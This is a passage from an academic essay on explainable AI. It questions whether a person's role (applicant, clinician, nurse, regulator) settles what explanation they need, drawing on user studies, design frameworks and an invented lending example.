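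Participants also differed in whether they wanted explanations at all, although Hoffman and colleagues had expected everyone to want more and better ones. Four said they did not care, or did not need to know, how a system worked, while only three explicitly said they wanted to know. Some hospital staff have expressed views similar to those of the four. In one study covered by the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." People can need an explanation without wanting one, but designers should not assume that everyone in a professional role wants the model explained.

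The interview counts are imprecise. Two participants were counted both among those who said technical details were unnecessary and among those who said people sometimes need them. This is possible because the researchers counted remarks about other people's needs together with remarks about the speaker's own. Participants talked about other people's needs more often than they affirmed their own, so some of the evidence is people in one role guessing what people in another need.

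Many participants wanted access to people more than they wanted better documents. One, who had worked beside a system's developers, said being on friendly terms with them made it "a lot easier to ask a lot of dumb questions". Others had looked for help through professional networks or on YouTube. Programme managers wanted vendors they could trust, and developers wanted to talk to people experienced in the work the system was for. Winikoff and colleagues later used this finding in their scoresheet for explainable systems, which has boxes for access to the developers and to trusted experts in the field. The equivalent for a refused applicant would be the phone number of someone who can look at the file.

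Sixteen of the 18 participants were men, all had postgraduate degrees, and the researchers recruited them through industry and professional contacts. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and the shortest took 15, which left little time to explore seven questions in depth. The participants were spread across many roles, so there were few people in any one role to compare. Nobody took part as a decision subject, so the interviews cannot show what refused applicants need, and few applicants could talk to a developer in person.

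### What people in one role know

The second premise is more plausible for roles that people have to qualify for. A lender can assume that its loan officers have completed its training, and a hospital can assume that its doctors have medical degrees. They cannot make similar assumptions about loan applicants or patients, who need no qualifications. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, a review of research on devices that interact with the nervous system, points out that patients differ in technical understanding and health literacy.

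Even a qualification guarantees only a minimum level of knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues found that people outside technical roles sometimes knew enough computer science to investigate why a model made certain kinds of error. Suresh and colleagues add that people's needs can change as they become more familiar with a model, even if their role stays the same. For example, a new loan officer may need to learn what a score of 430 means, and a year later may want to know why an updated model gives tenants lower scores.

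Some differences between people may not matter much, however. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people recruited online to imagine they worked for a social media platform and to check comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the screen showed the ten words that mattered most to the prediction. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and one of the traits, openness, were related to how well people actually understood the system.

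Nimmo and colleagues question tailoring explanations to detailed personal characteristics. Their results give some support to grouping people into broad categories, since a designer who ignored most of these characteristics would have lost little. But all the participants did the same task in the same imaginary job, so the study did not compare roles. The task also required no specialist knowledge, unlike reading a chart of Shapley values or a patient's test results.

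### What people in one role want

Institutions give some roles a purpose. A regulator who stops caring whether medical software is safe is neglecting the job, whatever their other interests. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports that clinicians found explanations of individual cases helpful, while regulators showed little interest in them and mainly wanted to know that clinicians could use the explanations safely. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a study of health apps, reports that users, developers, explainability experts and medical professionals disagreed sharply on how to validate the apps and which explanations they preferred.

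These results are good evidence that roles differ from one another, but they don't show that people within a role agree. In a survey reported in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, one doctor wanted an explanation when doing research but not during clinical work. If "clinician" and "researcher" are two roles, as a defender of the third premise could say, then the hospital cannot tell which role this doctor is in from its staff list, where the doctor presumably has one job title.

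The same problem arises with applicants, who may want to reapply, correct an error or contest a decision. The role "refused applicant" is easy to identify but covers all of these purposes. Narrowing it to "refused applicant who suspects that the recorded debt ratio is wrong" leaves only one purpose, which makes the third premise true almost by definition. However, to assign the narrower role, the lender would have to ask applicants what they suspect, which using roles was meant to avoid.

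What the public wants also depends on the kind of decision. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a UK study by van der Veer and colleagues in which members of citizens' juries chose between more accurate and more explainable systems. Between 86 and 92 percent preferred accuracy in healthcare, but preferences were the opposite in other areas, such as criminal justice. The jurors' role and the trade-off were the same each time. The claim that role settles needs could reasonably be restricted to people around a single system, but general lists that match "affected people" with one set of needs are not restricted in this way.

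### Time, timing and the model itself

Suppose two doctors have the same training and both want to check whether a model is right about a polyp. One is in the middle of a colonoscopy, and the other is reviewing the recording a week later. The second can study a detailed explanation that the first has no time to read. Knowledge and purpose therefore do not determine what explanation a person needs, unless "purpose" includes how quickly the person has to act.

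Liao and colleagues found that design practitioners also considered when someone was using a system and what kind of algorithm it had. People might need explanations while learning to use the system, after an abnormal result, when the system broke down, or when they noticed it had changed. The algorithm matters because people ask different questions about a simple formula than about a complicated model.

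These examples don't refute the fourth premise if it covers only one system at one moment and counts time pressure as part of the purpose. The premise is then close to a definition of what it means for an explanation to serve someone. But a person's role is less useful for applying it, because the lender's records show who applied for a loan but not whether the applicant has an hour to read the letter or anyone to ask about it.

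### Comparing doctors with doctors, and with nurses

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) studied variation within one profession. The researchers recruited five emergency doctors and five infectious-disease doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, and paired them across the two specialties by years of experience. Each pair independently judged the same ten real Covid patients. For every patient, the doctors saw predictions of whether hospital treatment was necessary and three explanations: a chart of Shapley values, a decision tree and a diagram of probabilities called a Bayesian network.

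The researchers measured agreement with *weighted Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. No pair reached 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, in rating any of the explanations. The infectious-disease doctors preferred the Shapley values in 72 percent of their judgements, but the emergency doctors did so in 44 percent and chose the decision tree in 36 percent. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts they already followed in their head.

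Most lists of roles would class all ten as "the doctor". But ten is a very small sample, and each pair combined two specialties, so the low agreement could reflect specialty, personal taste or both. The ratings also reflect the doctors' preferences more than their needs. On average, the doctors agreed with the predictions in 86 percent of cases, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases where half the predictions were wrong. A warning that the model was unreliable might have helped them more than the charts they liked best.

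Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared how important 39 nurses and physicians from two US health systems considered explanations to be. Participants considered five synthetic patients whom a model had identified as at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they saw feature importance, a counterfactual and a rule. On a scale from −2 to +2, the physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the exercise to 1.89 after it, while the nurses' stayed at 1.0.

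Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations matter less to nurses because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change. They also cite a study by Barda and colleagues in which physicians wanted insight into a patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly. Both points support the idea that people's roles affect what they need from explanations.

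However, role had no statistically significant effect on how much explanations increased participants' trust in, or understanding of, the model. Feature importance did best overall. The researchers also tested each profession's change in ratings separately, but a significant rise in one group and not the other does not establish that the groups differed. With only 39 participants, the study is also too small to show that nurses and physicians need the same thing.

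Brown and colleagues recommend tailoring new explanation methods to clinical roles, but their results better support having hospitals show everyone feature importance first and offer the other explanations on request. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

### Role as a first guess

Before anyone asks a person what they need, their role makes some needs more likely than others. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the conclusion of the four-premise argument. A lender that knows only that someone was refused a loan can reasonably guess that they would rather read about their own application than about how to retrain the model. Liao and colleagues treat role this way, as one of several factors that "tell where to look but not what to see".

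A single question from an applicant can be better evidence of what they need explained than their role is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 refused applicants suspect an error in their data, so the lender's standard letter focuses on how to qualify next time. An applicant then calls to ask where the lender got the figure of 35 percent for their debt ratio. If 80 percent of those who suspect an error would ask this, and 5 percent of the others would, the lender can expect the question from 80 people who suspect an error and 45 who don't. The chance that this caller suspects an error is 80 out of 125, or 64 percent, up from 10 percent before the call. The lender should now send the caller the source of the figure instead of more advice about income.

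*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes developers who revised their guesses about what clinicians needed by watching them use a model that predicted infants' risk of cerebral palsy. For the first infant, the model gave a risk of 1 percent. This matched the clinicians' own conclusion, but the result was still disappointing, and the developers realised they had to find out what else the clinicians needed. Later, the clinicians disagreed about an infant and gathered around the video to compare what they saw. The developers then produced a graph of the model's prediction for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could rewatch the parts with a high predicted risk and judge for themselves. The developers knew whom to watch because they knew the users were clinicians, but they got the idea for the graph from watching them.

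A guess about what people need explained can be revised only if someone can find out that it was wrong. A lender that prints no phone number on its letters will not hear from recipients who have a question about the debt ratio, and it may take their silence as a sign that the letters work.

### Assigning duties

The case for using roles is stronger in law, because a law has to state who must explain a decision before anyone knows what a particular applicant will want. Hummel and colleagues studied an intensive-care system and identified its developers as the provider under the EU AI Act, the hospital's management as the deployer and the patients as affected parties. Assigning duties this way requires only that people can identify the roles when the system is in use, so patients can differ in what they know and in their purposes. Someone with two roles can have two sets of rights or duties.

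A right to an explanation should not depend on what a person knows or why they ask. An applicant who asks out of curiosity has the same legal position as one preparing a complaint.

But we can know who owes an explanation to whom without knowing what a useful one would contain. Hummel and colleagues report that the hospital's management wants clinicians to accept the system, while patients strongly need correct and fair decisions. The organisation that owes the explanation may therefore prefer one that makes the system look good.

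### Limiting access, and the LoBOX proposal

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, defend the use of roles as part of a broader proposal called LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability"). They argue that nobody can make complex models fully transparent to everyone, so organisations should manage what remains hidden. An organisation would first remove avoidable obscurity, such as poor documentation. It would then restrict how it uses models that even experts cannot fully interpret, and rely on audits, appeals and other oversight to earn trust. It could return to an earlier stage in response to complaints or audit results.

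At each stage, people would receive explanations suited to their role. Herrera and Calderón use a distinction by Biecek and Samek between two kinds of explanation:

| | RED: research, explore, debug | BLUE: responsible, legal, trust, ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers, data scientists, compliance officers, institutional auditors | End users, patients, affected citizens, regulators, civil society advocates |
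| Typical content | Performance tests, feature importance, counterfactuals, how errors spread | Reasons in plain language, summaries of impact, ways to appeal |

The division mostly follows who works inside the organisation, which is a poor guide to what people need. A regulator investigating the invented lender's approval ratio of 0.70 needs much the same figures as the lender's own auditor, but gets the same kind of explanation as a patient. Herrera and Calderón acknowledge elsewhere that regulators have to evaluate whole systems. They also apply their labels inconsistently. In one example, a welfare agency starts giving rejected applicants specific reasons, references to the rules and a way to appeal. Herrera and Calderón call these changes RED, although the changes are BLUE by their own definitions.

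In their loan scenario, several banks use a model so complicated that similar applicants get very different explanations, which customers cannot understand or act on. The regulator requires the banks to publish differences in approval rates, submit to audits and an ethics board, let applicants complain to an ombudsperson, and have the model recertified before updating it. None of this requires anyone to predict what a particular applicant needs explained. The scenario is therefore a better argument for using roles to assign responsibilities than for using them to choose explanations.

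Herrera and Calderón describe LoBOX as conceptual and not yet fully operational, and the loan case illustrates the proposal without testing it. Some of the proposal's article numbers come from an earlier draft of the EU AI Act, which matters to anyone using it to check legal compliance. For example, it cites Article 61 for monitoring a system after launch, which the adopted Act covers in Article 72.

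Limiting access by role is easiest to justify when disclosure would harm someone, such as by exposing an earlier borrower's records. The claim that applicants don't need technical details is a much weaker reason, because some do. A lender could use roles to decide what each person receives by default, then consider each request for more detail individually and give a specific reason for any refusal.

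### Recruiting people for studies

A list of roles can help researchers notice whom they have left out, such as the decision subjects missing from Hoffman and colleagues' interviews. Recording participants' roles also lets researchers test whether roles matter. Brown and colleagues could compare nurses with physicians because they asked participants for their profession. They note that an earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues had more participants but reported them all as "clinicians", so its readers cannot make the same comparison.

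Recruiting by role becomes a problem when researchers treat everyone in a role as interchangeable. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) avoided this by comparing end users with different levels of knowledge about AI and about the application's subject. Researchers studying loan refusal letters could similarly ask applicants whether they plan to reapply, suspect an error or object to a rule. If 70 percent preferred advice on reapplying, the researchers could then check whether most of the other 30 percent suspected an error.

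## How older categories return in newer frameworks

Suresh and colleagues did not assign any of their seven objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, to a particular kind of person. An unordered list of seven is hard to use, and the natural way to order it is by time. They warned, however, that ordering the objectives by time could accidentally bring back the old categories.

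### From a need to a stage to a person

They give the warning in a single sentence, so it helps to spell out the steps:

1. A designer arranges needs by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. This seems harmless, since a loan officer has to act on a score before an applicant can contest the result.
2. Each stage brings a typical person to mind. Development suggests an engineer, daily use suggests a loan officer, and the aftermath suggests an applicant.
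3. The designer gives each need to the person who came to mind. Debugging belongs to development and engineers do the development, so the debugging tools go to engineers.

The designer reaches the conclusion of the four-premise argument without having to defend the claim that people in one role want the same thing.

### The four-phase chart

Suresh and colleagues responded with a deliberately loose chart of four phases: development, deployment, immediate usage and downstream impact. The chart shows the phases in which each objective "typically occurs", includes the two long-term goals, understanding and trust, in all four, and omits the smaller tasks. They also say that phases can repeat and that many different people can take part in each.

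The first two columns below give the chart's contents. The third adds someone who might have the same objective at another time.

| Objective | Phases marked | Someone who might have it in another phase |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | Development | Applicant who spots a wrong entry in a refusal letter |
| Comply with standards | Development, deployment | Auditor investigating last year's refusals |
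| Act on the output | Immediate usage | Refused applicant planning to reapply |
| Justify an action | Immediate usage | Manager answering a complaint months later |
| Know how one's data are used | Immediate usage, downstream impact | Former borrower whose record the lender is about to use for training |
| Learn about a domain | Immediate usage, downstream impact | Data scientist exploring the data before launch |
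| Contest a decision | Downstream impact | Doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis on the screen |

Some of these exceptions come from the researchers' own sample of papers. Under "act on the output", they included people who want to know what to change to get approval in future, a question that arises after a refusal. Under "contest", they included medical practitioners who disagree with something they see, presumably while using the system.

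The chart has no column for people, so it avoids the crudest version of the problem, but debugging is its weak point. Suresh and colleagues write that users who report bugs are contributing to the development phase. That keeps the chart consistent, but those users found the bugs while using the system, and they needed the information to find them then. A designer who used the chart to decide what to show during use would see no reason to include information for finding faults.

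Marking debugging in all four phases would fix this. But if every objective that could arise at any time were marked in every phase, designers would learn nothing from the chart. I think it reduces the risk without removing it, because readers take the second and third steps mentally.

### Low, medium and high

Later frameworks show how easily this happens. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, ask designers to settle who needs an explanation, what to explain and how to deliver it. They object to relying on professional titles, since developers, theorists and data scientists may all simply want to understand a model better. They want a classification based on goals, and they offer this one:

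| Group | Examples | Domain knowledge | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use outputs to support decisions |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust decisions |

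The examples are mostly professional titles, and Dhar and colleagues say the grouping draws partly on "life cycle roles". A patient who has managed their own heart failure for fifteen years counts as "low" in domain knowledge, and a software engineer who applies for a loan counts as "low" in technical knowledge. The grouping has no column for lived experience, which Suresh and colleagues designed their knowledge grid to include.

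Two further tables match the groups with methods and formats. Counterfactuals suit operators, validators and subjects. Circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a model's internal parts, suits only developers. Developers get numbers, and all the other groups get text.

Dhar and colleagues add important qualifications. They say that one person can hold several roles, that the scheme is guidance, and that the matches are "indicative starting points". They also depart from the matches in their worked example, in which a clinician uses a hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. They choose Shapley values, shown as a bar chart, although their table recommends that family of methods for developers and validators. They warn that treating "the clinician" as one user hides the difference between a senior cardiologist and an overworked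 junior doctor, and that designing for the clinician can exclude the patient.

The scheme did not stop its creators from thinking about individual users. It may work less well for a practitioner who copies the tables and skips the discussion, especially since the two sometimes conflict. The table of formats recommends interactive tools for operators and subjects, while the discussion says they appeal especially to developers, validators and skilled operators, so at least one of these matches must be a guess.

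### Three types of user

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have traditionally classified stakeholders by role. They argue that most users instead fall into three types according to another older category, expertise, in this case expertise in data analysis. All three types could also be job titles: *domain experts*, who know their field but little about machine learning; *data analysts*, who interpret results for them; and *data scientists*, who build the models.

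Each type comes with typical questions. A domain expert might ask "Is the model good?", an analyst whether it is fair, and a data scientist whether it would withstand a deliberate attack. The scheme describes analysts as "not interested in improving the system", but an analyst who found that the model was unfair would probably want to improve it. None of the three types covers the people the model makes decisions about, so if a refused applicant asks whether the model is fair, the scheme treats that as an analyst's question.

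Studies that Paterakis and colleagues review in the same paper don't fit these types well. Paterakis and colleagues recommend simple, high-level explanations for domain experts, but the 14 medical experts in a study by Wang and colleagues wanted detailed explanations and access to the raw data. The paper also suggests that non-experts may care about single predictions and machine-learning experts about the model's general behaviour. In a study of 36 people by Zöller and colleagues, however, the domain experts gave priority to global explanations, which describe that general behaviour. These are small studies of particular systems, so they don't show that domain experts in general want detailed or global explanations.

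Other frameworks start explicitly from roles. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) gives designers five steps, the first of which is to determine whether the explanation is for a developer, a regulator, a domain expert or an end user. Developers get the model's internal workings for debugging, and patients get simple wording. The fifth step is to refine the explanations with stakeholder feedback, but this happens after the role has shaped the choice of strategy.

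### Explanations written for a label

Software can now apply such categories automatically. The system in *Who Are You Explaining To?* explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to three audiences: clinicians, patients and data scientists. It starts from a fixed record of the prediction, the person's data and the Shapley values. For each audience, one language model plans the explanation, a second writes it, and a third checks it and can send it back for revision up to twice. Readers give no input at any stage, so every patient with the same record would get an explanation written to the same patient profile.

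The label changes the content as well as the wording. In the patient versions, factors that people can change, such as body mass index, moved up the list by an average of 0.62 places, and factors such as age moved down by 0.31. In the clinician versions they hardly moved. The patient versions also left out the recorded values. The researchers intended both changes. They probably did not intend the patient versions to convey less reliably whether a factor had raised or lowered the prediction. Another language model, used to extract this direction from each text, matched the original for 70 percent of factors in the patient versions and for all of them in the other two. A much simpler system, which told a language model to write for a patient, scored 99 percent.

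Most of the evaluation measured how well the texts fitted their labels. Three language models each sorted the texts from 208 cases by intended audience and made no mistakes, but texts written to a stereotype of patients would also be easy to sort. Fifteen people then rated the texts, five for each audience. The "patients" were people without medical or technical backgrounds, who may not have had either disease. They gave their texts 4.2 out of 5 for being understandable, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. They saw only the patient versions, so nobody knows whether some would have preferred the clinician's. Showing each reader all three versions would have been an easy way to find out.

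### Systems that take feedback

Two other systems from 2026 do respond to readers, though both begin with a label. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, describe explanations with four adjustable settings, each between 0 and 1: how technical the text is, how wordy, how deep, and how much it tells the reader to do. The initial settings come from a persona such as "patient" or "clinician". When a reader comments, the system turns the comment into a requested change between −1 and 1 for each setting and applies a fifth of it:

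new setting = old setting + 0.2 × requested change

One comment can therefore move a setting by at most 0.2. If the patient persona starts at 0.2 for technical detail and a particular patient wants 0.8, that patient has to comment at least three times. A patient who gives up after the first comment gets an explanation close to the persona's. In the test with people, three evaluators played assigned personas, so it can't show how long a real patient would persist. The settings also control only how the system presents its results. A reader can ask for a plainer account of their debt ratio, but no setting covers where the figure came from.

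Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, built a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people, for example on a building site. It estimates how attentive a user is and how much they understand, since a robotics expert may need a different explanation at the end of a long shift. But it still sorts users into three profiles (robotics experts, domain experts such as finance staff, and non-experts) and uses feedback from each profile to improve later explanations for that profile. If one non-expert complains that a text is too long, the next non-expert may get a shorter one. Vázquez and colleagues keep feedback optional because stating preferences takes effort and many people ignore requests for feedback. Pooling the replies helps people who never answer, but it assumes that they want what others with the same profile wanted.

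### A renumbered street

Suppose the council renumbers a street, and the invented lender's software records everyone on it as having just moved house. One resident earns 45,000, has a debt ratio of 30 percent and has lived there for six years. The correct score is 300 + 180 − 60 + 60 = 480, just enough for a loan. With zero years at the address, the score is 420, and the lender refuses the loan.

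A zero in that column looks normal to an engineer, because people do move. The resident would spot the mistake if the letter included the figure. But suppose the lender follows the rules for patients described above, leaving out recorded values and putting changeable factors first. It then advises the resident to earn 15,000 more, which is correct for the data on file but hides the error. The resident doesn't get the loan, and the lender misses its best chance to learn about a fault that affects the whole street.

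Reserving debugging for engineers does harm because it excludes other people who can spot errors. Suresh and colleagues cite Greenwood and Levin, who write about research done jointly with the people it concerns. They argue that local people notice errors quickly because they suffer the consequences, whereas researchers "rarely know whether they are right or not". To help correct errors, a resident would need only a list of the recorded inputs and an address for corrections, not an engineer's debugging software.

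Assuming that patients are ignorant causes similar harm. A person who has had diabetes for twenty years may know that a high glucose reading was taken the day after a steroid injection, which can raise blood sugar. If the explanation leaves out the reading, the patient cannot point this out.

Designing around the label can then make it seem accurate. Patients who never see their recorded values rarely ask about them, so designers may conclude that patients don't care about numbers. Steve Woolgar, a sociologist who studied a computer manufacturer, used the phrase "configuring the user" for a related process in which designers decide who the user is and the product then limits what real users can do.

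### When a coarse category is good enough

Coarse categories can be defended as cheap and often good enough. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a month, a ten-minute conversation with each would take 167 hours, roughly one employee's full-time job. A standard letter costs almost nothing, and many applicants may need nothing more. Vineis and colleagues cite researchers who regard fine-grained personalisation as a "rabbit hole" and prefer to focus on broad roles. Categories also let people learn why they were refused without first answering questions about themselves.

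This justifies using a category as a default, but not leaving information out. An uninterested applicant could skip three extra lines listing the recorded inputs in a few seconds, but without them the resident of the renumbered street loses a loan. A list of sixty inputs would be a burden, so a link to it would make more sense.

### Starting from people's questions

One remedy is to ask what a person wants to know before choosing an explanation. Liao and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer to a question and give designers a list of questions people might have. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, propose a questionnaire for the actual stakeholder, with a "needs card" to record the answers. The card includes the person's role and background but has separate sections for what they want to learn and for constraints on the explanation.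 A second card describes the technical properties of each explanation method. An expert then compares the two cards by hand, because one need may depend on several properties of a method.

Vermeire and colleagues refined the questionnaire on real cases, but when they published they were still conducting interviews and had no results on whether the questionnaire led to better explanations. They were also checking which questions people could not answer, which matters because someone who has never seen a counterfactual may not know to ask for one.

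Lists of questions can also bring the categories back. Paterakis and colleagues offer a bank of 112 questions, far more than most designers would think of on their own. But if a designer shows each type of user only the questions supposed to suit that type, the user's category again determines what they can ask. Applicants would benefit more if they could search the whole bank.

### Questions that rest on a misreading

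Even a good answer to a person's question may leave a misunderstanding in place. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each saw feature importance, a counterfactual, and a chart of how the score would change as one input varied. They mostly understood what each explanation showed, but they also drew conclusions it didn't support. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs changed in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. The invented loan shows why this is a mistake. Five more years at the address would have been enough for approval, but income had taken twice as many points off the applicant's score as time at the address had.

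Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that matched each question with a suitable explanation, which is what a simple question-led approach would recommend. Participants got the right information but were never told what was wrong with their earlier reading.

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to fix this. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the person's question. If not, it says why and shows one that can. Xuan and colleagues tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Some saw only an explanation, some also had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions without help. Six of these could not be answered from the explanation, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".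 The table shows how often people gave that response.

| Explanation | Explanation only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Chart of one input's effect | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Learning to answer "cannot tell" more often is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because people with the Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, rising from 68 to 80 percent for feature importance. Chatbot users spent about six minutes longer on the study, which could account for some of their lead over people who had only an explanation. The two chatbot groups took about the same time, so the difference between them is better evidence. The online study did not include the simpler chatbot that only matches questions with explanations, so the evidence against it comes from the nine interviews.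 Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

The Navigator responds to a person's question and to what is on their screen, so it does not need to know their role. But the researchers relied on a role when they planned the study. They started everyone with explanations of single predictions because the participants represented "lay decision subjects". Yet 77.5 percent of the questions participants asked the two chatbots went beyond the explanation they were given, and some were about the model in general. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, so real applicants might be less curious.

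A chatbot like this can explain only what it was built to explain. It could tell the resident of the renumbered street exactly how the incorrect value of zero years at an address affected the score, but the explanation would not correct that value.

### Designing with the people affected

Suresh and colleagues recommend involving affected people in the design itself, partly because these people may define errors differently, and partly because of who holds power over the design. They draw on *interest convergence*, the idea from critical race theory that powerful people tend to support changes that also serve their own interests. A team made up only of engineers and executives is therefore likely to produce explanations that suit its own members. Suresh and colleagues suggest that design teams use the knowledge grid on themselves to see whom they are missing. For example, if everyone on the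 lender's team owns a home, the team should notice that it has no one who knows what renting is like.

They argue for this approach but did not test it. The child-welfare study, in which parents helped reveal how an algorithm might fail, is some evidence that participation uncovers problems. It does not show that the resulting explanations work better for people who did not take part.

Participation also requires choosing participants, usually by category. A lender that invites one tenant may treat that tenant's opinions as those of tenants in general. Inviting several tenants and recording where they disagree would make this harder.

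Asking people about themselves also risks bringing back fixed categories. Suresh and colleagues suggest that designers could use a standard questionnaire to measure whether someone prefers intuition or deliberation, then offer examples to people who prefer intuition and analysis to those who prefer deliberation. A lender that asked once and stored the answers would have sorted its applicants into two new types, and could soon be writing a standard letter for each.
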